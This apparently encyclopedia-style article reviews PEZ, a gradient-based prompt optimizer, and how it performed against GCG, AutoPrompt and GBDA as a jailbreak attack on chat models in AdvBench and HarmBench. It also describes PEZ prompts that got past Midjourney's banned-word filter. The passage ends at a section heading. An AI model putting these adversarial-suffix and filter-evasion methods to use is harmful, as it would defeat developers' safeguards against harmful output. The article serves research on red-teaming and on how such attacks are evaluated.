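# The PEZ prompt optimizer and its record as a jailbreak attack

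## How PEZ works and what it was built for

PEZ is an algorithm that uses gradients to find text prompts for AI models. The name is short for "Hard Prompts made EaZy". Researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University introduced it in February 2023 in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023). They intended it mainly for finding a short text that makes an image generator reproduce the content of a given picture, and for finding a text that helps a language model classify sentences. Other researchers later used PEZ to attack chat models, usually as a baseline alongside a 2023 attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). PEZ is also one of the methods in HarmBench, a public benchmark of attacks on language models.

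### Prompts, embeddings and attacks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or word fragments. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. The embeddings of the whole vocabulary form a table with one row per token, or around 50,000 rows in the kind of models PEZ worked with.

A hard prompt consists of real tokens, so anyone can type it, while a soft prompt consists of embedding vectors that an optimizer chooses freely and that need not match any row of the model's embedding table. Soft prompts are easier to optimize because a vector can change by a small amount and the gradient gives the direction in which the result improves. But a soft prompt can't be entered in a text box, and it doesn't carry over to a model with a different embedding space. Hard prompts avoid both problems but are difficult to search for, because a token can't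 change by a small amount and a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 4 × 10³⁷ prompts of eight tokens.

One shortcut is to train a soft prompt and then replace each vector with the nearest token embedding in the vocabulary, an operation known as projection. Projecting only once, at the end, is not a safe way to get a good hard prompt, because a soft prompt can perform well on a task even when its nearest tokens are unrelated to that task. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Prompt Waywardness*. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) while pulling the vectors towards unrelated text, such as the instructions for another task. On four of the five tasks, the nearest tokens matched the unrelated text with an overlap score of at least 94%, and accuracy fell by 2% or less.

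A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. It is often an adversarial suffix, a run of optimized tokens appended to the request. Such a suffix is a hard prompt, so PEZ, a general hard-prompt optimizer, was an obvious thing to try. Using gradients to find a suffix is a white-box attack, because computing them requires the target model's weights. Researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of test cases in which the model shows the forbidden behaviour.

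### The PEZ loop

PEZ is a continuous relaxation: it looks for discrete tokens by optimizing continuous values in their place. It keeps a continuous prompt P, made of M vectors, and starts it at the embeddings of randomly drawn tokens. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. Each pass through the loop has three steps:

1. Project the continuous prompt to the nearest tokens: P′ = Proj(P).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss L at those tokens: g = ∇L(P′).
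3. Apply that gradient to the continuous prompt: P ← P − γg, where γ is the step size.

After a set number of passes, PEZ projects P one last time and returns the tokens.

PEZ is unusual in computing the gradient at one prompt, P′, and applying the update to another, P. The gradient is therefore always based on a prompt that someone could type, which isn't the case when a soft prompt is optimized first and projected only once. Small corrections to P can also add up over many passes, even when none of them is large enough to change a token.

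Wen and colleagues compared PEZ with a simpler procedure that they called AutoPrompt-SGD. It takes its name from AutoPrompt, the gradient-guided search that Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, developed for language models. AutoPrompt uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and then runs the model on the candidates to see which works best. That takes many extra runs of the model. AutoPrompt-SGD skips the testing, takes a plain gradient step and projects the result straight away:

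P ← Proj(P − η∇L(P))

Here η is the step size, and P is always a set of real tokens. Wen and colleagues chose this variant because it did better in their trial than AutoPrompt-SGD, which is AutoPrompt with a shortlist of one candidate. AutoPrompt is at its weakest with a shortlist of one, so this result doesn't show how PEZ would do against a search that tests many candidates.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the prompt is one token long, embeddings are two-dimensional and the vocabulary has three tokens, A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). The prompt starts at A, the gradient at A is (−1, −0.5) and the step size is 0.2. Each update then adds (0.2, 0.1).

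| Pass | PEZ: P after the update | PEZ: nearest token | AutoPrompt-SGD: before projection | AutoPrompt-SGD: after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.1) | A | (0.2, 0.1) | A |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.2) | A | (0.2, 0.1) | A |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.3) | B | (0.2, 0.1) | A |

After three passes, the continuous prompt lies 0.5 from B, about 0.67 from A and about 0.92 from C, so PEZ switches to B. AutoPrompt-SGD always returns to (0, 0). It could leave A only with a step size above 0.5. In a real vocabulary, the distances between tokens vary, so no single step size suits them all.

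The example also shows a weakness in PEZ, which does not check whether B has a lower loss than A before it switches. The gradient at A describes the loss only near A, and B is some distance away, so the switch may increase the loss. If it does, the only correction comes from later gradients, computed at B, which may push P somewhere else.

### Where the idea came from

The loop descends directly from research on neural networks with very coarse weights. In *BinaryConnect* (2015), Courbariaux, Bengio and David wanted networks whose weights take only the values +1 and −1, because these replace many multiplications with additions, which take less computation. A single training update is far too small to flip such a weight, so they kept a precise, real-valued copy of every weight. They used the copy's rounded value, +1 or −1, to compute outputs and gradients, and added the resulting updates to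 the precise copy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the version with simple rounding had a test error of 9.90%, compared with 10.64% for an ordinary network without added regularization.

Li, De and colleagues (2017), in *Training Quantized Nets*, analysed why this works. Tom Goldstein, a co-author of that paper, is also a co-author of the PEZ paper. With w for the weights, α for the step size and Q for rounding, they wrote the BinaryConnect update as

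w ← w − α∇f(Q(w))

PEZ uses this update with the prompt in place of the weights and projection in place of rounding. Li and colleagues also described rounding the weights after every step without keeping a precise copy. When the updates are much smaller than the gap between permitted values, the weights may never leave their starting point, which is what happens to AutoPrompt-SGD in the example above. Wen and colleagues call this repeated projection "stochastic rounding", but in Li and colleagues' terms it is closer to deterministic rounding, since projecting to the nearest token involves no chance.

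It is less clear how much of the theory carries over to prompts. The convergence proofs of Li and colleagues assume convex losses and permitted values on an evenly spaced grid. A language model's loss is not convex in its prompt, and token embeddings do not form a grid. Even in the convex case, the guarantee for BinaryConnect applies to the precise copy of the weights, while the rounded weights may keep flipping between values. The rounded version is what matters for PEZ, because it is the prompt the user gets.

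### Finding prompts for images

The main experiments in the PEZ paper concern images. They use CLIP, a model with one encoder for text and one for images, which places matching texts and pictures close together in a shared space. PEZ searched for a prompt whose CLIP representation was as similar as possible to that of a target picture, using 1 minus their cosine similarity as the loss. The image generator, Stable Diffusion 2, uses the same text encoder as the CLIP model in the experiment, so a prompt that suits one should suit the other. This also avoided computing gradients through the generator.

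Wen and colleagues took 100 pictures from each of four collections: LAION (pictures from across the web), MS COCO (everyday photographs), Celeb-A (celebrity portraits) and Lexica.art (AI-generated art). They ran 3,000 optimization steps per prompt and averaged the results over five random seeds. They then scored how closely the generated pictures resembled the targets, using a larger CLIP model that was not used in the optimization.

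| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

CLIP Interrogator writes a caption with a separate captioning model, then adds phrases from a bank of more than 100,000 artist names and prompt keywords. PEZ came close to it on LAION with about a tenth of the tokens and no keyword bank, and beat it on portraits, for which the bank has few useful words. PEZ also beat AutoPrompt-SGD on every collection, but by less than 0.01.

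The gap between PEZ and AutoPrompt-SGD was much wider when the step size changed. PEZ gave similar scores for step sizes from 0.001 to 100, while AutoPrompt-SGD fell towards the level of a random prompt at the low end. This matches the one-token example, but with a real vocabulary. The continuous copy seems to have improved reliability more than prompt quality, since a well-tuned AutoPrompt-SGD did nearly as well.

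Lengthening the prompt kept lowering the loss that PEZ was minimizing, but beyond about 16 tokens the generated pictures did not improve, which Wen and colleagues attributed to overfitting. The prompts mixed relevant words with gibberish and the occasional emoji. Some of the gibberish mattered. In one prompt for a picture of a surfer, an apparently meaningless token was necessary for a coherent image.

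Newer methods have since overtaken PEZ at this task, though not on every measure. *Visually Guided Decoding* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write the prompt while CLIP guided the choice of words. At 16 tokens, PEZ produced closer images than the basic form of this method on all four collections. With LLaVA, a language model that can also process images, the new method beat PEZ on three of the four. PEZ kept its lead on Celeb-A, 0.622 to 0.546, although the paper's text reports that the new method scored best on all four.

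*Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) ranked PEZ last of five methods on the CLIP similarity of the generated images, across three collections and three image generators. PEZ took about 191 seconds per image, compared with 16 for the method of Kim and colleagues. The top-ranked method also recovers the random noise from which the generator starts, so its lead does not come from better prompts alone.

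### Finding prompts for text classification

For text, Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find ten tokens that help GPT-2 Large classify an input when placed in front of it. Two tasks were to tell positive reviews from negative ones (SST-2 and Amazon), and the third was to sort news items into four topics (AGNEWS). They also tried a version that added a small term to the loss to reward fluent text.

On AGNEWS, PEZ reached an accuracy of 77.06%, against 74.36% for AutoPrompt-SGD. On the review datasets, the hard-prompt methods performed about equally. A soft prompt did far better on all three tasks, reaching 92.76% on AGNEWS. For images, by contrast, the soft prompt scored well below PEZ on every collection because it did not transfer well from CLIP to the image generator. When the same model is used for both optimization and testing, restricting the prompt to real tokens lowers accuracy substantially.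 The experiment does not show whether the gap of almost 16 points on AGNEWS arises because no ten-token text does as well as the best vectors or because PEZ fails to find the texts that do.

Hard prompts can be moved between models, and PEZ prompts did well in this setting. The researchers took the five best SST-2 prompts from GPT-2 Large and tested them on larger models. On OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, PEZ prompts with the fluency term averaged 72.39%, against 65.28% for AutoPrompt-SGD and 58.72% for the question template alone. Results were more mixed when AGNEWS prompts moved from GPT-2 Large to the larger GPT-2 XL. PEZ scored 59.45% without the fluency term and 67.59% with it, against 63.79% for AutoPrompt-SGD. Scores varied widely between PEZ prompts on both OPT-6.7B and GPT-2 XL, so the exact margins deserve little weight.

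### The Midjourney demonstration

The PEZ paper has a short safety section on word filters. The image service Midjourney had banned prompts containing a keyword linked to a famous copyrighted photograph, the 1984 portrait *Afghan Girl*. The Intercept (2023) documented Midjourney's use of such bans with an error message from April of that year that identified a single forbidden word. Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find a prompt that avoided the banned word but had a similar representation in an openly available text encoder. Midjourney accepted the prompt and produced an image that closely reproduced the photograph. The researchers then excluded more words, as a defender extending the list might, and again found prompts that got through.

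A word filter compares strings, but many different strings can have nearly the same effect on an image generator, because it responds to the text encoder's output. The demonstration needed no access to Midjourney's weights, but it was a single case on one service, with no success rate over a set of test prompts. Wen and colleagues suspected that only detectors that examine a request's content, not its wording, could deal with the problem.

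Some services have since gone beyond word lists. After Midjourney banned images of two politicians, PetaPixel found that it also refused a prompt that described them by office without naming them (*Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump and Biden Ahead of Election*, 2024). The video company Runway runs safety classifiers on both the prompt and the finished output, according to McDowell's *Moderation in Real Time* (2026).

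Wen and colleagues did not test a jailbreak of a chat model. The language models in their experiments, such as GPT-2 and OPT, were not trained to refuse requests, and Midjourney's word filter checked the text of the prompt. A chat model's refusals come from its own weights, so avoiding certain words in a request is often not enough to get past them.

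## The first jailbreak comparison with AutoPrompt and GCG

In July 2023, five months after the PEZ paper, a team from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind tested PEZ on chat models that refuse harmful requests. Their paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues), introduced GCG and used PEZ, AutoPrompt and GBDA as baselines. Other researchers had already tried automatic search on such models, and some had reported that they could not find reliable attacks.

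### The target-string loss and AdvBench

A prompt optimizer needs a number to minimize. In the image experiments this was the distance between a prompt and a picture, but a jailbreak has no obvious equivalent, because a model can comply with a harmful request in many different words. Zou and colleagues got around this by choosing only the opening of the reply, in which the model agrees and restates the request. Their loss is the negative log probability that the model gives to this opening. For a prompt x and a target y of H tokens, this target-string loss is

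L(x) = −log p(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_H₋₁)]

If the target has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.92. A loss of zero means the model is certain to begin its response with the target.

The idea is that a model that starts by agreeing will usually go on to answer. Zou and colleagues included the restated request in the target because a suffix could make a single agreeable word likely by telling the model to ignore the request and do something harmless. Even the longer target is only a proxy for harm, since the model can agree and then write something useless. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) similarly points out that the GCG suffix with the lowest loss does not always produce a jailbreak.

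The team also built a benchmark, AdvBench, with two tasks:

- **Harmful strings.** The model must output one of 500 harmful texts exactly. They include threats, misinformation and discriminatory statements, and average 16 tokens. The whole text is the target, and the optimized tokens make up the entire user prompt.
- **Harmful behaviours.** The model must make a reasonable attempt to carry out one of 500 harmful instructions. The target is only the agreeable opening, and the optimized tokens form a suffix to the instruction.

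An uncensored chat model generated the test cases from examples the researchers wrote. The list of behaviours contains duplicates and near-duplicates, so 100 test cases carry somewhat less information than 100 unrelated ones would.

### How AutoPrompt and GCG choose tokens

GCG builds on AutoPrompt: both shortlist replacement tokens by gradient and then test them on the model. Suppose a position holds token a, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's embedding. Replacing a with another token w should change the loss by roughly

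(e_w − e_a) · g

where e_w and e_a are the two embeddings. This estimate is cheap, since one gradient gives it for every token in the vocabulary. It is also unreliable when the two tokens are far apart.

AutoPrompt, as Shin and colleagues published it, works on one position at a time. It shortlists the k tokens with the best estimates for that position, runs the model once on each resulting prompt and keeps the best. GCG makes a shortlist for every position in the suffix, draws a random batch of single-token replacements from all the shortlists, measures the true loss of each and makes the replacement with the lowest loss. GCG can therefore change whichever position offers the largest gain in the batch, while AutoPrompt largely wastes a step if it picks a position where no replacement helps much.

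The one-token example from the previous section shows what the testing adds. The prompt starts at A, where the gradient is (−1, −0.5). Suppose the true losses are 2.0 for A, 2.4 for B and 1.5 for C.

| Token | Loss estimated from the gradient at A | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The gradient ranks B above C as a replacement for A, but B is worse than keeping A. A method that tests both candidates picks C. With a shortlist of one, it would test only B.

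PEZ doesn't compare losses, so it moves to B on the third pass. It then computes the gradient at B and applies it to its continuous prompt, which is at (0.6, 0.3). A gradient of (0.5, −1.5) would move the continuous prompt to (0.5, 0.6), and PEZ would switch to C. A gradient of (1, 0) would move it to (0.4, 0.3), and PEZ would return to A.

### GBDA

The third baseline, GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), is a continuous relaxation like PEZ. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues at Facebook AI Research developed it to make text classifiers give wrong answers (*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, 2021). GBDA keeps a probability for each vocabulary token at each position. During optimization, the model receives a blend of token embeddings, weighted by a randomly perturbed version of those probabilities. The perturbation, known as Gumbel-softmax, imitates drawing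 a single token while still allowing a gradient. At the end, GBDA draws real tokens from the probabilities.

GBDA differs from PEZ mainly in that it computes the gradient at blends of tokens rather than at real tokens, so some of the texts it samples may fail even when its loss is low. Guo and colleagues therefore sampled several texts and checked each against the classifier.

On its original task of fooling text classifiers, GBDA cut the accuracy of the language model BERT at sorting news items into topics from 95.1% to 2.5%. But a classifier has only a few possible answers, and any wrong one counts as a success, so making a chat model produce a particular sequence of tokens is a much narrower target.

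### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues attacked two open-weight chat models, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the first 100 strings and the first 100 behaviours. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, and Vicuna-7B was trained on ChatGPT replies. Each method optimized 20 tokens over 500 steps. PEZ and GBDA optimized 16 prompts in parallel from random starting points, and the researchers kept the best one at the end. AutoPrompt and GCG tested 512 candidates at each step.

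| Model | Method | Exact strings: ASR | Exact strings: loss | Individual behaviours: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 11% |
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 4% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 95% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 4.5 | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 5.0 | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 0.9 | 45% |
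| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 0.3 | 56% |

PEZ reached a slightly lower loss than GBDA on both models, but neither method produced a single exact string. This is unsurprising given the losses, because an exact match requires every token to be correct and the average string has 16 tokens. If the losses are averages per token, which is the usual convention, a loss of 2.3 means that Vicuna gave each correct token a probability of about 10%. GCG's loss of 0.1 corresponds to about 90%.

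PEZ's 11% success rate on Vicuna behaviours is weak evidence that it found any working suffixes, because Vicuna sometimes complies without an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Vicuna 50 unmodified AdvBench requests. Vicuna complied with 24% of them according to a language-model judge, and with 4% according to a separate classifier. The generation settings differed from those in the 2023 comparison, so these figures can't simply be subtracted from PEZ's 11%. PEZ had no successes on Llama-2, which is harder to jailbreak.

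The researchers also tested whether one suffix could work on many requests by optimizing it on 25 behaviours and trying it on 100 others. On Vicuna, PEZ succeeded on 3% of the new behaviours, compared with 98% for both AutoPrompt and GCG. On Llama-2, PEZ succeeded on 1%, AutoPrompt on 35% and GCG on 84%.

GCG's 84% is well above the 56% it achieved on Llama-2 with a separate suffix for each behaviour. This is odd, since a suffix that works on one request should be easier to find than one that works on many. The reason may be that a suffix for a single request can overfit, making the agreeable opening likely without making the model comply, while a suffix that has to work on 25 requests has less room to overfit.

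### Was the comparison fair to PEZ?

Every method had 500 steps, but a step of GCG costs far more than a step of PEZ. Running the model on a prompt takes one forward pass, and computing the gradient takes a backward pass as well. According to *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026), a backward pass requires about twice as much computation as a forward pass. On that basis, the cost per step in forward-pass equivalents was:

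- **PEZ:** 16 prompts × (1 forward + 2 for the backward pass) = 48
- **GCG:** 1 forward + 2 for the backward pass + 512 candidate tests = 515

GCG therefore used almost 11 times as much computation as PEZ. The rule of two may overstate PEZ's computation because it comes from training, where about half of the backward pass computes gradients for the model's weights, according to *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025). An attack doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't need those gradients. Without them, PEZ's total falls to about 32 and GCG's to 514, a ratio of 16.

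On the first estimate, PEZ would have needed about 5,400 steps to use as much computation as GCG did in 500. That is close to the 5,000 steps that Wen and colleagues ran to find the text prompts they transferred between language models.

The budget given to each attack can change which one ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared two other jailbreak methods on Vicuna, one that rewrites the request and one that wraps it in a fictional story. Rewriting led 64% to 32% when it had up to 25 attempts and the story had one. When each had at most five attempts, with one line of rewriting instead of five, the story led 66% to 16%.

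Differences in compute probably don't explain the whole gap in the 2023 results. PEZ's full run used about as much compute as the first 47 steps of GCG, and Zou and colleagues observed that GCG quickly reached a comparatively low loss on the exact strings. But only later researchers compared the methods at equal compute.

The comparison between AutoPrompt and GCG is better controlled because both tested 512 candidates per step. But the shortlist had 256 tokens per position, and AutoPrompt searched only one position per step, so it had only 256 different replacements to test. If it ran 512 tests, at least half were repeats. GCG could choose from 5,120 replacements across 20 positions. Some of GCG's lead may therefore come from testing more distinct candidates, though that is itself a benefit of searching every position.

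### Why AutoPrompt won this time

AutoPrompt far outperformed PEZ here. This is consistent with PEZ's better results in its own paper, where the baseline was AutoPrompt-SGD, which tests no candidates. Wen and colleagues didn't use the full AutoPrompt method because its extra forward passes required a lot of compute. Zou and colleagues ran the full method, including those passes.

The full AutoPrompt need not have required a prohibitive amount of compute. Shin and colleagues tried shortlists of 10 as well as 100 when they searched for prompts to classify film reviews. With a shortlist of 10, a step on one batch of examples takes about as much compute as 13 forward passes, compared with 3 for a single PEZ prompt. A comparison using a shortlist of 10 would have shown much earlier whether testing candidates was worth the extra compute.

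### GCG on newer models

The 2023 success rates are now mainly of historical interest, because Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat are old models and GCG does not do equally well on newer ones. In August 2025, Tan, Li and colleagues at the company Hydrox AI tested it on three newer models in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. They scored the replies in two ways. A refusal-phrase check counted a reply as a success if it contained no stock phrase such as an apology, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the reply was actually harmful.

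GCG's success rate on AdvBench, as judged by GPT-4o, was 62.6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. The rate for GPT-OSS-20B rose to 12.3% on requests for harmful code. Tan and colleagues attributed the decline to model size, but their comparison can't establish that because the three models come from different developers and also differ in training. They also ran a smaller attack than the original, with 200 steps and 100 candidates per step, so 4.0% is not an upper limit on GCG's success rate against GPT-OSS-20B.

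The refusal-phrase check gave much higher figures: 93.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 68.7% for Llama-3.2-1B. It counts any response without a listed phrase as a success, even if the model writes nonsense, changes the subject or answers with an obvious joke. The check also failed on GPT-OSS-20B because that model's written reasoning rarely contains the listed phrases.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared the check with a language model that scored how specific and convincing each reply was. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared the check with a human reader's labels. The table gives the results for GCG and the number of candidates tested in each run (steps multiplied by candidates per step).

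| Source | Model | Candidates tested | Refusal-phrase check | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20,000 | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 20,000 | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 128,000 | 90% | 34% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 128,000 | 74% | 28% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 2-7B | 128,000 | 34% | 18% |
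| Wan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6,400 | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Wan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 6,400 | 6.3% | 5.0% |

The gap looks small in the last two rows only because the attack rarely worked. Across the two models, the check counted 68 successes among 1,040 replies, and the human reader rejected 27 of them. The check also missed 7 replies that the reader counted as successes. The only reader was one of the researchers, and another person might have judged some replies differently.

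The rates in those rows are probably low in large part because the search was small. Zou and colleagues tested 256,000 candidates per run, 40 times as many, when they reported a 56% rate on Llama-2.

The 2023 paper's own figures for behaviours may be somewhat inflated too. It defines success as a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction and allows for human judgement, but all three later papers trace the refusal-phrase check back to it. The exact-string results don't have this problem, because they count only replies that match the target. Lenient scoring wouldn't help explain PEZ's poor results either, since it would have raised PEZ's success rate along with the others. On Llama-2, PEZ still scored 0% on individual behaviours and only 1% with a shared suffix on new behaviours.

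## PEZ in the HarmBench benchmark

The 2023 comparison tested PEZ on only two chat models and used a lenient check for success. A much broader test followed in February 2024, when *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attacks on 33 models. The team came from the Center for AI Safety, Microsoft and several universities, and two of its members had helped develop GCG.

### What HarmBench measures

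Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test setups in earlier work on automated jailbreaks, which made results from different papers hard to compare. One overlooked setting was the length of the model's reply. Changing it alone could shift the ASR by up to 30% under the refusal-phrase check. HarmBench sets the length at 512 tokens and has the model always pick its most likely next token, so the reply isn't random.

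The benchmark has 400 text behaviours of three kinds:

- **Standard (200).** Self-contained harmful requests, similar to those in AdvBench.
- **Contextual (100).** Requests that come with a background text and refer to it.
- **Copyright (100).** Requests for the text of copyrighted books or song lyrics.

Another 110 behaviours involve images and are not included in the PEZ results. The researchers wrote the behaviours by hand, partly to avoid the repetition in AdvBench, which by their count has only 58 distinct behaviours. The contextual requests are harder to answer with a search engine. In a small trial, one of the researchers spent ten minutes on each of 20 requests and found answers to half of those from AdvBench but to none of the contextual ones.

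For standard and contextual behaviours, the judge is a Llama 2 13B model that the researchers trained to imitate GPT-4's verdicts. It counts a reply as a success if the target model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if it does it badly. For example, code with errors counts, but a vague answer or a general discussion of the topic doesn't. This separates a model's willingness to comply from its competence. The stricter copyright test requires the reply to contain the protected text itself, so every attack scores low on it.

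The judge agreed with human labels on 93.2% of a validation set, compared with 69.9% for the refusal-phrase check. The difference was largest on harmless text. When the researchers presented random harmless paragraphs as replies, the judge classified 98.0% of them correctly and the refusal-phrase check only 28.2%.

When most replies are refusals, a judge can agree with human labels on nearly all of them and still miss many jailbreaks. Wan and colleagues ran HarmBench's judge on 1,040 GCG replies that one of them had labelled. It disagreed with the labels on 27 replies, but it missed 21 of the 48 that the human reader counted as successes. Most of the misses came from Llama-3-8B, often on requests for misinformation. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is also in HarmBench, the judge missed 5 of 22 successes but gave an ASR of 4.4%, close to the reader's 4.2%. A HarmBench score near zero therefore doesn't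 rule out a few successes, but this error is too small to explain the large gaps between attacks on Llama 2.

Researchers also disagree about what the judge should count. HarmBench's labels are based on whether the model produced the requested behaviour. *CourtGuard* (2026), which judges replies against written safety policies, gives more weight to whether the reply would help someone cause harm, and attributes some of its disagreements with HarmBench's labels to this difference.

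### The HarmBench version of PEZ

For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues adapted the version of PEZ that Wen and colleagues published so that it optimizes a suffix to a harmful request, using lessons from GCG and following the 2023 comparison. They did the same for GBDA, AutoPrompt and UAT (Universal Adversarial Triggers), a 2019 method that, in HarmBench's version, updates each suffix token once using a gradient estimate. HarmBench therefore tested PEZ as GCG's developers and their colleagues adapted it, and a version tuned by PEZ's inventors might do better.

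PEZ needs gradients, so it can run only on models with open weights. The results cover 19 of these. They leave out two larger open models, Qwen 72B and Mixtral 8x7B, which have no scores for any attack that optimizes a suffix directly against the target model.

The PEZ scores also seem to be averages over several suffixes per request. On the 100 contextual behaviours, every PEZ score is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be with five suffixes per request. If only one of the five works, the request counts as a fifth of a success. In 2023, Zou and colleagues instead kept the best of 16 prompts. Someone who could try all five suffixes would probably succeed on more requests than the HarmBench score indicates.

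### PEZ compared with a direct request

The table shows the average ASR of five suffix attacks on the same 19 models. The first column of figures also includes the copyright behaviours.

| Attack | All behaviours | Standard | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 29.0% | 32.2% | 47.6% |
| GBDA | 29.8% | 34.0% | 47.1% |
| UAT | 30.8% | 35.7% | 48.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 43.7% | 54.9% | 60.3% |
| GCG | 54.3% | 69.1% | 74.8% |

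PEZ comes last overall, though GBDA and UAT are less than two points ahead. AutoPrompt and GCG again do much better. On the 320 test behaviours alone, which developers may not use to tune their attacks, PEZ averages 28.8% and GCG 54.2%, almost the same as their overall averages.

Some of PEZ's 29% ASR may not be due to the attack, because some models comply without one, as Vicuna sometimes did. HarmBench measures this by sending each request unchanged. On the published averages, PEZ has an ASR of 32.2% on standard behaviours, compared with 23.9% for these direct requests, and 47.6% on contextual behaviours, compared with 46.2%.

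That comparison is misleading because the two averages cover different models. The average for direct requests includes all 29 text models. Eight of these are closed models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, that PEZ was not tested on and that comply with only about 14% of direct requests on average. A fair comparison has to use the same 19 models for both averages.

HarmBench doesn't report that comparison, but its tables give each model's score. Each figure below is the mean of the 19 scores in a column.

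| Behaviours | Direct request | PEZ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (200) | 562.0 ÷ 19 = 29.6% | 611.0 ÷ 19 = 32.2% |
| Contextual (100) | 1,004.0 ÷ 19 = 52.8% | 904.4 ÷ 19 = 47.6% |
| Copyright (100) | 101.0 ÷ 19 = 5.3% | 76.4 ÷ 19 = 4.0% |

Weighting each kind by its number of behaviours gives the overall rate for direct requests:

(200 × 29.58 + 100 × 52.84 + 100 × 5.32) ÷ 400 = 29.3%

The same calculation for PEZ gives 29.0%, which matches the published average. Over all 400 behaviours, requests with a PEZ suffix succeeded about as often as requests without one. GCG's 54.3% is 25 points above the direct-request rate on the same models.

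PEZ's small lead over direct requests on standard behaviours comes from two models, Koala 13B and Baichuan 2 7B. Without them, direct requests lead 30.5% to 30.1%. PEZ did better than direct requests on seven of the 19 models, worse on ten, and the same on two. On contextual behaviours, direct requests did better on 14 of the 19.

An attack can do worse than no attack. The optimized tokens stay in the prompt even when they don't work, and they may distract a model that would otherwise have complied.

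### Differences between models

The averages conceal very large differences between models. These are the results for five of them on standard behaviours:

| Model | PEZ | Direct request | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 18.2% | 21.5% | 90.0% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 37.6% | 14.0% | 80.5% |
| Koala 13B | 61.9% | 29.5% | 83.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 90.5% |

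PEZ's highest score is on Zephyr 7B, whose developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful answers. Zephyr complied with 83.0% of the requests without a suffix, so the 79.6% with PEZ suffixes is almost no evidence of how well the attack works. It does show that Zephyr is unsafe, but direct requests show that without any optimization. Even GCG added only 7.5 points.

Koala 13B, by contrast, complied about twice as often with PEZ suffixes as with direct requests, so the suffixes must have got it to answer many requests that it would otherwise have refused. It is less clear that PEZ's optimization caused the increase. GBDA and UAT had even higher success rates on this model, at 71.7% and 75.5%. Having another language model rewrite the requests, without optimizing them against Koala, raised the rate from 29.5% to 45.3%. It may just be easy to disrupt Koala's refusals by changing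 the prompt. A test with random suffixes of the same length would help settle this, but HarmBench doesn't include one.

Models that usually refuse are a better test of a jailbreak because the attack has more refusals to overcome. Nine of the 19 models complied with fewer than 15% of direct requests on standard behaviours. On those nine, the average ASR was 6.4% for direct requests, 9.9% for PEZ and 57.3% for GCG. The two Baichuan models account for most of PEZ's successes in this group. On the three Llama 2 models, PEZ had no successes on standard behaviours, while GCG's ASR ranged from 28.0% to 36.0%. This matches PEZ's 2023 result on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with more requests and a stricter judge.

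### A low PEZ score is poor evidence of safety

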